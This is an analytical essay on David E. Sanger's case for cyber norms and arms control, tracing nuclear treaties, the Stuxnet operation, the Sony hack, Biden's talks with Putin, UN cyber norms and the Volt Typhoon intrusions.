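# David E. Sanger's case for norms and arms control in cyber and AI

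## Nuclear controls and the Stuxnet attack, to 2017

David E. Sanger is an American journalist who has worked for The New York Times since 1982 and became its chief Washington correspondent in 2006. He wrote some of the first articles on North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, and he and his colleague William J. Broad investigated the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. His four books are *The Inheritance* (2009), *Confront and Conceal* (2012), *The Perfect Weapon* (2018) and *New Cold Wars* (2024). In *Confront and Conceal* he described how the United States and Israel had used computer code to wreck machinery in an Iranian nuclear plant. That story led him to argue, as he has ever since, that states use cyberweapons every day without the kind of public doctrine and agreed limits that were developed for nuclear weapons.

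### What the nuclear era built

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Nuclear arms control developed alongside declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use a weapon or respond to an attack. In 1985, for example, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Such statements are not binding, but adversaries and the government's own generals plan around them. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attackers that it will fail or do them more harm than good, also depends on the other side having some idea of what the response would be.

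The nuclear treaties came piecemeal. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. In later treaties, too, the superpowers mostly limited what they could verify. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

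Missiles in silos were easy to verify. A silo is a large concrete shaft that takes months to build and never moves, so a satellite can photograph it during construction and every year afterwards. This is why Washington and Moscow counted launchers when they first capped their long-range missile forces in 1972. Photographs don't show how many warheads a missile in a silo carries, so the later treaties required each side to hand over data about its forces and let the other's inspectors onto its bases.

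New START, in force from 2011, was the last of these agreements. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for on-site inspections, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. NTI says the series of treaties helped cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Sanger said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2019) that treaties worked because a small group of countries had complete control of the weapons.

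The model has since weakened badly. New START expired on February 5, 2026 with no successor. *After New START* (2026) points out that the United States and Russia now have no legally binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, though FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that his offer did not include verification. Donald Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Washington wanted a new agreement that would also deal with China's growing arsenal, and that China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

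The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the summit a missed opportunity and noted that negotiations had still not begun. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

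The declaration has outlasted the limits. That is mildly encouraging for someone like Sanger, who puts more weight on declared policy than on treaties, but it also shows how easily a government can repeat a declaration.

### Olympic Games

Sanger's question about cyberweapons came out of a single operation, a joint American and Israeli effort to sabotage Natanz, the plant where Iran enriched uranium. The American code name was Olympic Games, and the computer code used in the attack became publicly known as Stuxnet. Much of what is publicly known about how two presidents ran the operation comes from Sanger, who relied on mostly unnamed officials. He described it at length on American radio, in Fresh Air's *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), and again at the Carnegie Council in January 2019, when the US government still did not acknowledge the operation.

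In Sanger's account, George W. Bush had run out of options. After the Iraq war he had no credibility left on other countries' weapons programmes, he expected little from negotiations, and he did not want Israel to bomb Natanz. General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, and a group of intelligence officials brought him a proposal to attack the plant's controllers, the industrial computers that run the centrifuges.

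A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at supersonic speed. If the speed changes too sharply, the machine spins out of control and breaks apart. To cause this remotely, the attackers first had to learn how the Natanz plant was wired. Because the plant had no connection to the internet, they got a piece of code called a beacon inside through either a spy or an engineer who didn't know he was carrying it. The beacon mapped the plant's electronics and sent the map to the US National Security Agency and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200.

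The two agencies then wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003 and handed over centrifuges it had bought from A.Q. Khan, who had also supplied Iran. American officials used these to build a replica of Natanz at the Energy Department's national laboratories and attacked it with the worm. They brought the wreckage of a centrifuge to the White House Situation Room to show Bush, who approved the operation.

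Inside Natanz, the code changed the data in the controllers to make the centrifuges speed up and slow down. It recorded the plant's normal readings before each attack and played them back to the control room during it, so the operators saw nothing wrong while the machines were failing. At one point the Iranians posted people with radios in the centrifuge hall to report what was happening. Each version of the worm broke something different. Iranian managers fired staff and took far more centrifuges out of service than they needed to, which was part of the plan. One official told Sanger that the aim was "to make them feel stupid".

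Barack Obama inherited the programme in 2009. Sanger reports that Obama reviewed it every few weeks over a large map of the centrifuges and kept asking whether the worm could spread and cut the power to hospitals or nearby towns.

Stuxnet spread across the internet in the summer of 2010. Sanger's explanation is that a new variant, written largely in Israel, had been deployed without full testing. When an Iranian engineer plugged a laptop into the controllers for routine maintenance, the worm copied itself onto the laptop, and it began to spread when the engineer later went online. Hundreds of thousands of copies turned up around the world but did almost no damage, because the code acted only on systems with 164 machines attached. Sanger and Broad recognised the target because they knew from years of covering the Iranian programme that Iran arranged its centrifuges in groups of 164.

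Whether the worm escaped from Natanz isn't settled. Sanger says that he and his colleagues at first believed someone had released it outside in the hope that it would find its way in. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky traced the earliest known infections to five organisations in Iran outside Natanz, which fits that first theory better.

Obama asked his advisers whether to stop, then decided to continue. Two more variants followed quickly, and the last destroyed just under 1,000 of the about 5,000 centrifuges Iran had running. The US estimated internally that the attacks had delayed Iran's weapons capability by 18 months to two years. Some outside experts told Sanger that Iran had recovered much faster.

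According to Sanger, Obama privately warned his staff that every country already attacking the United States, or hoping to, would use the American operation to justify its own attacks. This warning is the part of the story that matters most for Sanger's later argument. Sanger himself said in 2012 that the United States had "essentially legitimized" the use of cyberweapons against a country with which it was not at war.

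By 2019 he thought the warning had come true. He cited Iranian operations that wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, attacked American banks, hacked a small dam north of New York City, and erased hard drives at the Sands casino in Las Vegas.

These all came after Stuxnet, but that alone doesn't show that Stuxnet caused them or that Iran used it as an excuse. Sanger himself says the Sands attack was instead motivated by the casino's owner, Sheldon Adelson, publicly suggesting setting off a nuclear weapon in the desert as a warning to Tehran. And foreign hackers were inside American networks well before 2010. The narrower claim that holds up better is that after Olympic Games, Washington struggled to argue that breaking another country's infrastructure with code in peacetime was out of bounds, because it had done so itself and would not discuss it.

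### Sony and Nitro Zeus

In 2014 the United States was itself the target of a cyberattack, and its government could not decide what had happened to it. Sony's film studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about two journalists sent to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. North Korea first wrote to the UN secretary-general asking him to block the film. When that failed, its hackers spent months inside Sony's network learning how the accounting, production and archive systems connected, and they leaked embarrassing emails. Around Thanksgiving, employees arrived to find a picture of their boss's severed head on their screens, put there to distract them while the attackers erased their hard drives. By Sanger's account, about 70 percent of the company's computer systems went down in two and a half minutes, and Sony had to get old machines out of the basement to print paychecks.

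Sanger reports that Obama's first reaction was "this just sounds like vandalism", but adds that Obama knew it was more than that. A foreign state had destroyed property on American soil for a political purpose, to stop a film from coming out, but nobody had died and the target was a private company. The attack could be seen as vandalism, sabotage or an act of war, and each would call for a different response. A president would not face that uncertainty after a nuclear strike. In December Obama publicly blamed North Korea and promised a proportional response. Early in January 2015 he ordered sanctions, which Sanger doubts the North Koreans noticed among the many already in place.

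The government named the culprit within weeks but had no settled idea of how to respond to a state-run attack of this size. Sanger thinks attackers calibrate their operations on the bet that Washington won't know how to classify them. He also believes that the mild treatment of Russia in the same period had consequences. Russian hackers were then inside the State Department, the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the administration did not call them out because it regarded the intrusions as ordinary espionage. Putin "must have thought", Sanger says, that the Democratic National Committee would be safe to attack too. That is a guess about Putin's reasoning, though it fits the order of events.

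The United States was meanwhile preparing a much larger attack than any North Korea had carried out. Nitro Zeus was a classified plan in case of war with Iran, drawn up before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Sanger calls it the first big battle plan of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. It called for shutting down Tehran's electric grid and communications in the first 24 hours, on the theory that a paralysed country might not need bombing. Sanger says that many people would die, but probably fewer than if the United States bombed the whole city.

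Nitro Zeus was never carried out, and the nuclear agreement removed the immediate reason for it. Nitro Zeus still complicates any proposal to put power grids off limits, because the American military had made attacking one central to a war plan.

### The leak inquiry

Sanger's reporting on Olympic Games led to a criminal investigation. Members of Congress accused the White House of leaking secrets to make Obama look strong in an election year, and the columnist Peggy Noonan called the disclosures childish. Sanger answered in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2012) that Iran had learned of the attack in 2010, when the worm got out, and had publicly blamed the United States and Israel long before his book appeared. He also said he had taken his material to officials before publication and left out details at their request.

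The FBI looked for Sanger's sources by questioning scores of officials whose phone, text or email records showed contact with him. In Poynter's *New York Times reporter most closed control freak administration I've ever covered*, Sanger describes a memo ordering White House and intelligence staff to keep any emails they had exchanged with him. After that, people he had known for years stopped talking to him. Obama's press secretary, Jay Carney, disputed the general complaint that officials had gone quiet. He told Downie (2013), in *The Obama Administration and the Press*, that a steady flow of anonymously sourced stories disproved it.

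Investigators caught Cartwright, the general who had brought the idea to Bush. In October 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. James E. Cartwright* charged him with falsely denying that he was the source of any of the quotations agents showed him from Sanger's book. Prosecutors also said that he had disclosed classified information, some of it top secret, to two reporters, according to the Justice Department's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*. Cartwright maintained that he was not the source of the story, the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Retired US general charged with lying in Stuxnet leak case* (2016).

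Sanger wrote to the court on behalf of General James E. Cartwright, whose lawyers quote the letter in *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright* (Craig, Sloan and Gants, 2017). Sanger said that he had written much of the book before he interviewed Cartwright, that the White House had suggested the interview, and that Cartwright's cautions "weighed heavily" in his decisions about what to withhold. Obama pardoned Cartwright in January 2017, before the judge sentenced him.

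All this gives Sanger a personal stake in his argument that secrecy has stifled debate about cyberweapons. He makes his living from officials who are willing to talk, and he watched the government prosecute one of them over an operation it would not admit to. But he was concerned about how cyberweapons were being handled before the leak inquiry began. In the Fresh Air interview, broadcast on June 4, 2012, he complained that nobody had worked out a theory of when to use them comparable to the one strategists developed for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The Justice Department assigned prosecutors to the leaks later that week.

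## Sanger's case for cyber norms, 2018 to 2019

Sanger published *The Perfect Weapon* in June 2018 and spent the next several months explaining it to lawyers, foreign-policy groups and interviewers. Most of the book is reporting on particular attacks. The argument he drew from them hardly changed from one talk to the next, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cyberweapons are cheap, deniable and adjustable, so states use them constantly, at a level too low to start a war.
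2. Secrecy has kept Americans from debating these weapons in public as they once debated nuclear ones, and he credits that debate with making nuclear policy more restrained.
3. A government that hides what it can do, and keeps its own code in other countries' power grids, can't credibly ask those countries for restraint.
4. Washington should therefore speak openly about its capabilities and policy, name the countries that attack it, and give up some options of its own.

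### Why states use cyberweapons so freely

In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *New York Times' David Sanger on Cyberattacks*, a video interview, Sanger says that attackers like cyberweapons because they can adjust the severity of their attacks to avoid a military response. He adds that cyberweapons cost little, whereas a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, and only nine countries have built one. Speaking in September 2018 to the Federalist Society, an American conservative legal group, he estimated that 35 to 40 states could launch a sophisticated cyberattack, up from a handful five or six years earlier.

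Tracing an attack can take weeks, months or years, and the attacker may not be a soldier. Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit that broke into many American companies, passed some of its work to freelancers in their twenties. Sanger says some of them may not have known they were working for the government.

Sanger told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a nuclear weapon has an on/off button, while a cyberweapon works more like a thermostat. At a low setting, it is an updated wiretap. At a higher setting, it can alter data, such as the blood types in the US military's medical records. At a still higher setting, it can wreck machinery, as it did at Natanz. Sanger thinks Washington would probably have used force if North Korea had bombed Sony's computer centre. Washington responded to the North Korean hack with sanctions, although the hack probably did more damage than a bomb would have.

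Poor countries gain the most from this. North Korea has fewer internet addresses than most city blocks in a large American city, so the United States has little to attack in return.

Sanger's own reporting suggests, though, that cyberattacks are cheap only when the aim is theft or vandalism rather than precise physical sabotage. He likes to say that an attacker needs only some young talent, some code stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA) and a case of Red Bull. The WannaCry attack of 2017 roughly fit that description. A group called Shadow Brokers got hold of NSA tools, and North Korea added a fairly crude payload and disrupted British hospitals. But Sanger also says that serious attacks take months or years of patient work inside a network, which is why terrorist groups had hardly tried them. The Olympic Games operation took two intelligence agencies and a replica of the target.

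### Aeroplanes and atom bombs

Sanger finds the early history of military aviation "more useful than the nuclear analogy". People developed the aeroplane for good purposes, he says, and then turned it to war, as they later did with computer networks. Armies first used it to do old jobs faster, then someone mounted a machine gun on it, and by 1945 an aeroplane had dropped an atomic bomb, which nobody in 1908 could have imagined. Although the Wright brothers were American, Sanger points out that Germany and other countries had planes in the First World War before the United States did. He thinks cyber is at about the stage aviation had reached in that war, because governments have the delivery vehicle but don't yet know what it will carry.

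This comparison suits the technology better but offers less hope for limiting it. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted them, and bombers burned whole cities in the next world war. Sanger returns to the nuclear era for a hopeful precedent, drawing on its public debate rather than its treaties.

Sanger's history of the argument over when to use nuclear weapons starts with General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to use them against the North Koreans and the Chinese. Dwight Eisenhower described them as just another bullet in the arsenal. William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, wanted them available there. By the 1980s, Sanger told the Carnegie Council, public debate had led Americans to conclude that they would use nuclear weapons only for national survival. The government kept secret how it built and stored the weapons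 and who could launch them, but people argued openly about when to use them.

Before writing the book, Sanger reread Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which gave ordinary readers a theory of how to deter the Soviet Union. Kissinger also argued that a limited nuclear war was possible. Sanger thinks that idea has aged badly, but critics could attack it because Kissinger had published it. In June 2018, Sanger said on The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Episode 223 with David Sanger* that cyber had no equivalent and that the United States had "enormously powerful weapons in search of a guiding principle".

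Sanger's history is too simple. As the Soviet arsenal grew, presidents had good reason to be careful with nuclear weapons whatever the public thought, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from debate. The United States also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Sanger told the Federalist Society that the Trump administration, in its 2018 nuclear policy, reserved the right to use them in response to a devastating non-nuclear attack on American infrastructure. He took that mainly as a threat against cyberattackers. So the public debate made some uses of the bomb much harder to defend, but it didn't permanently settle when the bomb could be used.

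### What secrecy costs

Sanger blames the lack of debate about cyberweapons largely on the intelligence agencies, which developed most of these weapons and are secretive by habit. He learned years later that the Obama administration had briefly considered admitting to Olympic Games after the code became public. It would have told the world that the United States had written the code and that this was a tiny fraction of what the country could do. The intelligence agencies shut the discussion down.

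The New York Times's own reviewer, in a piece Gulf News reprinted, wasn't persuaded. He thought that the country lacked a cyber doctrine because the technology was still young, and that exposing more intelligence sources and methods wouldn't help the public understand the main issues. Sanger's favourite precedent gives the reviewer some support, because Kissinger's book came out twelve years after Hiroshima and *The Perfect Weapon* came out only eight years after Stuxnet escaped. But the public debate Sanger wants mostly depends on governments disclosing their policies, such as whether they consider hospitals fair targets, and they can do that without revealing which flaws they have found in which machines.

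Secrecy also makes it awkward to complain about other countries' implants, the code they hide in foreign networks for later spying or sabotage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict*, a panel held soon after the book appeared, Sanger described a warning from the Department of Homeland Security about Russian malware in American utilities. He had asked the department if it wanted other countries to read the same intent into American implants in their systems. Officials told him they only defended American systems and didn't answer questions like that. Sanger put the number of American implants abroad at more than 100,000, and probably several hundred thousand, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

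Many of those implants may be only for spying, but a country that finds one can't be sure, because spies and saboteurs use the same methods to break in. IT World Canada quotes the book's argument that Russian and Iranian hackers won't stop planting malware in the American grid "unless we are willing to talk about giving up our own implants".

Robert Knake, who had worked on cyber policy in the Obama White House, said on the panel that the United States had barred its spies since the 1950s from stealing trade secrets for American companies. The White House wanted to state this publicly so that it could ask China to do the same, but getting the intelligence agencies to agree took about two years. Knake said a statement about power grids would be much harder, because the United States would have to decide how it wanted others to treat its own intrusions. He also recalled that when Iran attacked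 American banks, the banks told the government they thought they were being punished for Stuxnet. Sanger argued that officials could hardly discuss whether they had put the banks at risk while refusing to acknowledge Stuxnet.

A country can ask for limits on weapons without first giving up its own. Washington and Moscow negotiated nuclear treaties while each had thousands of warheads pointed at the other, but they had to admit that the warheads existed and offer to trade concessions. Sanger's demand that Washington be willing to talk about its own implants is about as modest, and that makes it stronger.

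### Naming attackers and showing strength

Sanger wants Washington to attribute cyberattacks publicly more often, meaning to say who carried them out. His best example, apart from the Russian intrusions that the Obama administration kept quiet about, is the theft of about 22 million security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human-resources agency. The government offered the victims a year of free credit monitoring, though the thieves wanted intelligence, not credit card numbers. By Sanger's account, the only official who ever publicly blamed China was James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who did so by mistake and later had to back off.

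Sanger also wants the United States to disclose more of its cyber capabilities. Steve Bruner, a retired US Army officer who reviewed the book, understood its main recommendation to be that Washington should reveal its offensive power and use it publicly to deter attacks. Sanger told Fitch that the country would clearly have to use cyberweapons much more often than it did then.

Laura Galante, a cybersecurity analyst on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, pointed out that cyberweapons are often written for one target and become outdated, which makes showing them off less useful. The United States could boast about Nitro Zeus, but the boast might mean little within six months or a year.

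Sanger's reporting on North Korea supports Galante's point. In 2014 Obama ordered more cyberattacks on North Korea's missile programme, and its Musudan missile then failed in about 88 percent of tests. Kim Jong-un suspended the Musudan in October 2016 and switched to a different technology, which had only one significant failure in roughly half a dozen launches. Sanger believes the sabotage caused some of the Musudan failures, but he can't say how many, and he doubts that the people running the programme can either. Washington can build a general reputation for skill at cyberattacks, but it can't display a cyberweapon the way it displays a missile.

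### The off-limits list

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct by states, which need not be legally binding. Sanger thinks almost anyone could draft the norms he has in mind. He told his Carnegie Council audience that they could do it together over breakfast, and then did it himself:

- electric grids;
- emergency responders and the communications they depend on;
- hospitals, nursing homes and other places that house vulnerable people;
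- election systems.

The Washington Times (2018) found much the same proposal in the book, with hospitals and emergency responders among the protected targets.

Sanger expects American intelligence agencies to object when they see the list. On elections, he imagines them saying that the United States interfered in Italy in the 1940s and in Latin America in the 1950s and 1960s, and that a future president might rather tip an election than fight a war. On power grids, they would cite plans like Nitro Zeus, which offered a chance of beating Iran without firing a shot. Sanger presents this as a guess ("I suspect", "I bet") and quotes no official making the objection, but Knake's story about trade secrets makes it believable.

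Sanger told the Federalist Society that, in theory, the list would not apply in wartime. So a ban on attacking grids wouldn't strictly forbid a plan like Nitro Zeus. But an army that wants to shut down a grid on the first day of a war has to break into its computer systems during peacetime, and anyone writing a serious norm would have to decide whether to allow that.

Stewart Baker, the host of The Cyberlaw Podcast and a former NSA lawyer, doubted that American restraint would change what others did. When Sanger worried about the precedent set by hacking another country's missile controls, Baker said that others would do it anyway and asked who would enforce a norm if America's nuclear missiles failed to fire. Sanger agreed that others would do it and joked that the enforcement period would be very brief, but he argued that Washington's own attacks still made it harder to create a norm against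 such attacks. Baker suggested that many Americans would rather hit back twice as hard and accept the consequences. Sanger compared this to arming teachers to stop school shootings.

Sanger favours the Digital Geneva Convention, a proposal promoted by Microsoft and its president, Brad Smith, for rules that protect civilians from state cyberattacks. Sanger calls it "the least bad idea of a series of bad ideas". He argues that the original Geneva Conventions are useful even though governments break them. Syria's Bashar al-Assad violated them constantly, Sanger said, but people at least understood that his conduct was unacceptable. Sanger also likes that the Red Cross, not a government, organised the original conventions, and he wants companies to start on cyber norms while governments hold back.

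The Geneva precedent supports Sanger's case less than he suggests. The founders of the Red Cross started the process, but the Swiss government called the 1864 conference, and states signed the result as a binding treaty. Sanger borrows the treaty's name and purpose for a looser arrangement. This may be why reviewers described his position in stronger terms than he used in his talks. In a review posted by Harvard's Belfer Center, David Von Drehle praised him for applying ideas from both the Geneva Conventions and nuclear arms control.

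### His doubts about treaties

Sanger told the Carnegie Council that "treaties don't work" for cyberweapons. A nuclear deal with Moscow solved about 90 percent of the problem for Washington, he argued, but criminals, terrorists and teenagers also have cyberweapons, and they don't sign treaties. He asked the Federalist Society how an agreement would cover freelancers, or companies that attack their rivals. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the technology moves too quickly for treaties.

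He says much less about verification. In five talks and interviews about the book in 2018 and 2019, he never explicitly discusses how anyone would check that a country was keeping a cyber treaty. He comes closest when discussing "defending forward", the US military idea of stopping attacks at their source abroad. He imagines American forces finding Chinese hackers preparing an attack and destroying their computers. China's president then phones to complain that the machines held educational software for young children. Sanger puts Washington's chance of proving otherwise, especially in public, at "about zero".

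That is an argument against striking first. It also suggests that cyber treaties would be hard to verify, because an inspector looking for banned code would face the same denials and have no missile silo to photograph. But Sanger doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

Scholars who favour a binding cyberwar convention have answers to most of this. They concede that nobody could count cyberweapons, so they propose banning certain uses instead, such as attacks on civilian targets. Nuclear treaties had to limit possession because a single use would be catastrophic. After a cyberattack, investigators usually have time to work out who did it, so the treaty's members would need to investigate attacks rather than search for arsenals. A ban on conduct would also go out of date more slowly than a ban on particular tools, which partly addresses Sanger's worry about fast-moving technology.

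Cyber norms can address Sanger's objection that teenage hackers don't sign treaties by making each government responsible for the hackers it directs and requiring it to act against others operating from its territory. Similarly, governments that signed the treaty banning chemical weapons have to outlaw those weapons at home, so the ban also covers people who didn't sign it. Sanger's own reporting shows that the hardest attacks take patience and skill that few groups have without a state's support. His objection is fairly weak against a treaty meant to stop governments from sabotaging power grids, though it is strong against one meant to stop all hacking.

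These scholars want a joint international body to investigate major attacks and identify who was responsible. Their model is the monitoring system designed for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, a planned network of 337 facilities that shares its data and analysis with countries that couldn't collect it themselves. Findings from a neutral body would be more believable than one government's accusation. They also argue that a convention would strengthen deterrence by defining what counts as an attack and what response is proportionate. Threats to retaliate would be clearer, and a government that broke an explicit rule would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding. Sanger wants similar clarity from American declaratory policy.

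A treaty can also do some good without verification. The US National Academies give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provision for checking compliance but still states a norm that its members' declared policies have to respect. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme.

The proposed investigating body may struggle to get the evidence it needs. The best evidence about who launched an attack often comes from spying, and the agencies that wouldn't admit to Olympic Games are unlikely to share their sources with an international panel. A treaty that bans only use would apply once an attacker turned off the power, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. It would do little about the danger Sanger stresses most, which is implants that lie dormant in a grid and that their owners can always call espionage.

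Still, supporters of a convention can answer more of his objections than he allows. They can't overcome the reluctance of powerful states, above all the United States, to give up weapons they expect to need. Supporters regard that reluctance as the main obstacle, and Sanger also cites it to explain why there is no off-limits list. An agency that wants to keep the option of tipping a foreign election has as much reason to resist a voluntary norm against doing so as to resist a treaty.

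## How limits on cyberattacks have fared since 2018

### The norms governments already had

Diplomats had already drafted most of the cyber norms that Sanger offered to draft over breakfast. Experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel but not Iran or North Korea, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, says the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on all UN members to follow it. All UN members later reaffirmed the norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*.

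None of the 11 norms mentions elections, but one comes close to Sanger's list: a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or disrupt the services it provides to the public. Under other norms, governments should not knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, and should not interfere with the technical teams that respond to cyber incidents.

The wording leaves large gaps. The infrastructure norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that the norms don't restrict anything international law otherwise allows. The infrastructure norm doesn't clearly cover an implant that sits in a power grid without damaging it. The norms also provide for no inspectors or penalties.

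Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who favoured cyber norms, acknowledged the sceptics' best example in Arab News' *Cyber showdown* (2021). Shortly after agreeing to the 2015 report, Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid and interfered in the American presidential election. Governments had therefore agreed to much of Sanger's list three years before his book came out, and Russia had already violated it. No leader had yet handed the list to another and threatened a response.

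### The sixteen sectors

Joe Biden tried to set limits on cyberattacks when he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on June 16, 2021. A month earlier, a Russian criminal gang called DarkSide had hit Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers on the East Coast began panic buying fuel. In Geneva, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure. He told reporters afterwards that they should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021). The two presidents asked experts from both countries to work out what was off limits.

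Biden's list of 16 sectors was much longer than Sanger's. It included energy, health care and communications, but also finance, chemicals and information technology. One sector, commercial facilities, includes casinos and film studios, so the list would have protected both the Sands and Sony. A list that long is hard to enforce because few would believe Washington would retaliate for attacks on all of them. Nye reported another objection, that naming some targets might imply the rest were acceptable to attack. Some critics thought Biden should have based his warning on how much damage an attack did, whatever its target.

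At the press conference, Sanger asked Biden whether he had told Putin what the penalty would be or had left it vague. Biden answered that Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capability, and that if Russia violated "these basic norms, we will respond with cyber", but he gave no further details. *The Lawful Losers*, a study of how democracies respond to cyberattacks, describes such vagueness as a long-standing American habit of "instrumental ambiguity", meant to keep a president's options open and complicate an adversary's calculations. Putin denied any Russian role in attacks on America and suggested that he wasn't interested in such limits, according to the South China Morning Post's *Biden and Putin call Geneva talks 'positive', 'constructive'*.

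Biden said it would be clear within six months to a year whether the two countries had an arrangement that began "to bring some order". Less than three weeks later, over the July 4 weekend, another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, broke into Kaseya, a Florida software company, and through it attacked between 800 and 1,500 businesses. At about the same time, hackers who appeared to work for Russia's SVR intelligence agency breached a contractor for the Republican National Committee. Sanger and his colleague Nicole Perlroth treated both attacks as tests of Biden's red lines in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Attempted hack of Republican National Committee, likely of Russian origin, tests Biden*.

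On July 9 Biden phoned Putin and told him to act against the gangs even if the Russian state wasn't sponsoring them. Asked later whether the United States might attack the criminals' servers, Biden said yes. Sanger and Perlroth (2021), in *Biden warns Putin of action on ransomware groups*, described the call as an apparent ultimatum. They also wrote, in their own voice, that the established rules of the Cold War no longer applied to this kind of conflict.

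Four days later REvil's websites disappeared. In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Sanger gave three possible explanations: US Cyber Command had shut the sites down, Putin had ordered them closed, or the gang had decided to lie low. He didn't choose between them, but reported some signs that the pressure had come from Russia. The gang resurfaced that September. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested a group of alleged members and said it was acting at Washington's request. About six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cyber talks ended.

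This was a poor test of Sanger's idea in one respect, because he wanted states to stop attacking certain targets, whereas Biden and Putin argued mostly about criminals. The security company Recorded Future found close ties between the gangs and Russian officials, according to an article in The Record about its report, but the officials let the hackers largely run their own operations. Putin could therefore tolerate an attack on a listed sector without having ordered it.

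The episode also exposed a problem with declaring a policy openly. Paul Rosenzweig, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sanger that after threatening Russia in public, Biden would have to show the public what he had done. But some of the most effective operations are hard to carry out publicly without revealing American capabilities. In the same article, Sanger quoted Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, who thought repeated American threats with light penalties were "self-defeating". Sanger's proposal for more openness needs to address this problem, because a declared limit loses credibility each time someone crosses it without a visible response.

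### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had hidden code in telecommunications systems in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Sanger's New York Times article *Chinese Malware Hits Systems on Guam. Is Taiwan the Real Target?* (2023) explained that Guam, a Pacific island with a large American air base, would be central to any American military response to an invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

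Two months later, Sanger and Barnes reported in *U.S. hunts Chinese malware that could disrupt military operations* that the intrusions had begun at least a year before Microsoft's announcement and extended to the power, water and communications networks that supply American bases at home and abroad. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen officials and industry experts. A congressional official called the code "a ticking time bomb". Officials agreed that China was responsible but disagreed about whether it mainly wanted to slow the military or to disrupt civilian life. They weren't sure how well an attack would work, and many thought that power and communications could be restored within days.

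The hackers were hard to find because they mostly stole or imitated the passwords of network administrators instead of exploiting software flaws. They logged in with those passwords and behaved like ordinary users, a method called "living off the land". The implants rarely communicated with Beijing, so investigators had little traffic to trace. Some American officials considered leaving the code in place and watching it, but the White House decided to remove it.

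The government took a firmer public position in February 2024. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) confirmed intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water systems. It said the evidence strongly suggested that China was preparing destructive attacks for a major crisis or conflict. Jen Easterly, who ran the US cyber defence agency, thought investigators had probably found only "the tip of the iceberg".

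China publicly denied hacking and accused the United States of being a far larger offender. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission.

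China dismissed the Volt Typhoon accusation by pointing to American hacking, which partly supports Sanger's argument that American implants undercut American complaints. Sanger and Perlroth also reported in 2021 that when Russia put code in the American grid, the United States put code in the Russian grid and made sure the Russians saw it. The Russian code was believed to still be there.

But China reportedly gave Taiwan, not American implants, as its reason. It would want to delay American forces on their way to Taiwan even if the United States removed all its implants. The same utilities serve military bases and the towns around them, so China could describe them as military targets. Talking about American implants might make Washington's complaints more persuasive, but it probably wouldn't remove China's main reason for planting its own.

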